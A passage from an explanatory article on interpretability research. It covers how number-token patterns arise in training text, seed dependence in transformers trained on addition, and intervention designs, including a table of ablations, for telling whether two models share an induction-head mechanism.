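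They then replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency. The spikes remained, but the classifier's score fell to chance. The spikes can therefore come from word frequency alone, while the usable pattern depends on the contexts in which numbers appear. A model trained on the original text also later learned to add long numbers markedly faster than one trained on the altered text.

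Whether seeds agreed depended on the task. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with two seeds for each of two training algorithms. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, every run developed similar, usable patterns. When each number fitted in one token, the patterns varied with the seed and training algorithm. With one algorithm, one seed learned a general solution and the other never did. Their explanation is that adding long numbers in three-digit pieces forces the model to work with remainders after division by 1,000, while the single-token version can be solved in many ways.

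### What would show that two models share a mechanism

Matching loss curves, learning times or internal representations can suggest that two models share a mechanism, but a direct test requires an intervention. If the models work the same way, the same change to corresponding parts should have the same effect on both.

Researchers would need to decide how to match parts between the models before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could search through hundreds of heads until they found two whose removal had similar effects. They should also compare the effects on individual inputs, not just on the average loss, and use several seeds of each model. Removing randomly chosen parts would give a baseline.

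The intervention must also distinguish between the mechanisms that could produce the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues describe two induction routes, and removing the final head would stop copying in both, so it would not show which one a model uses. More precise interventions should separate them, assuming that no other part of the model compensates.

| Intervention | Route that matches the preceding token | Route that copies a position |
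|---|---|---|
| Remove the later head | Copying stops | Copying stops |
| Erase each position's record of the preceding token | Copying stops | Copying continues |
| Scramble the position copied by the earlier head | Copying continues | Copying stops |

These results can be hard to interpret because another head may compensate for the one researchers remove. The behaviour may then hardly change, even though the model normally relies on the removed head. Researchers can check for this by measuring how other heads respond to the intervention, or by removing several heads with the same function at once. Tigges and colleagues suggest that similar compensation may help keep performance stable when heads change roles during training.
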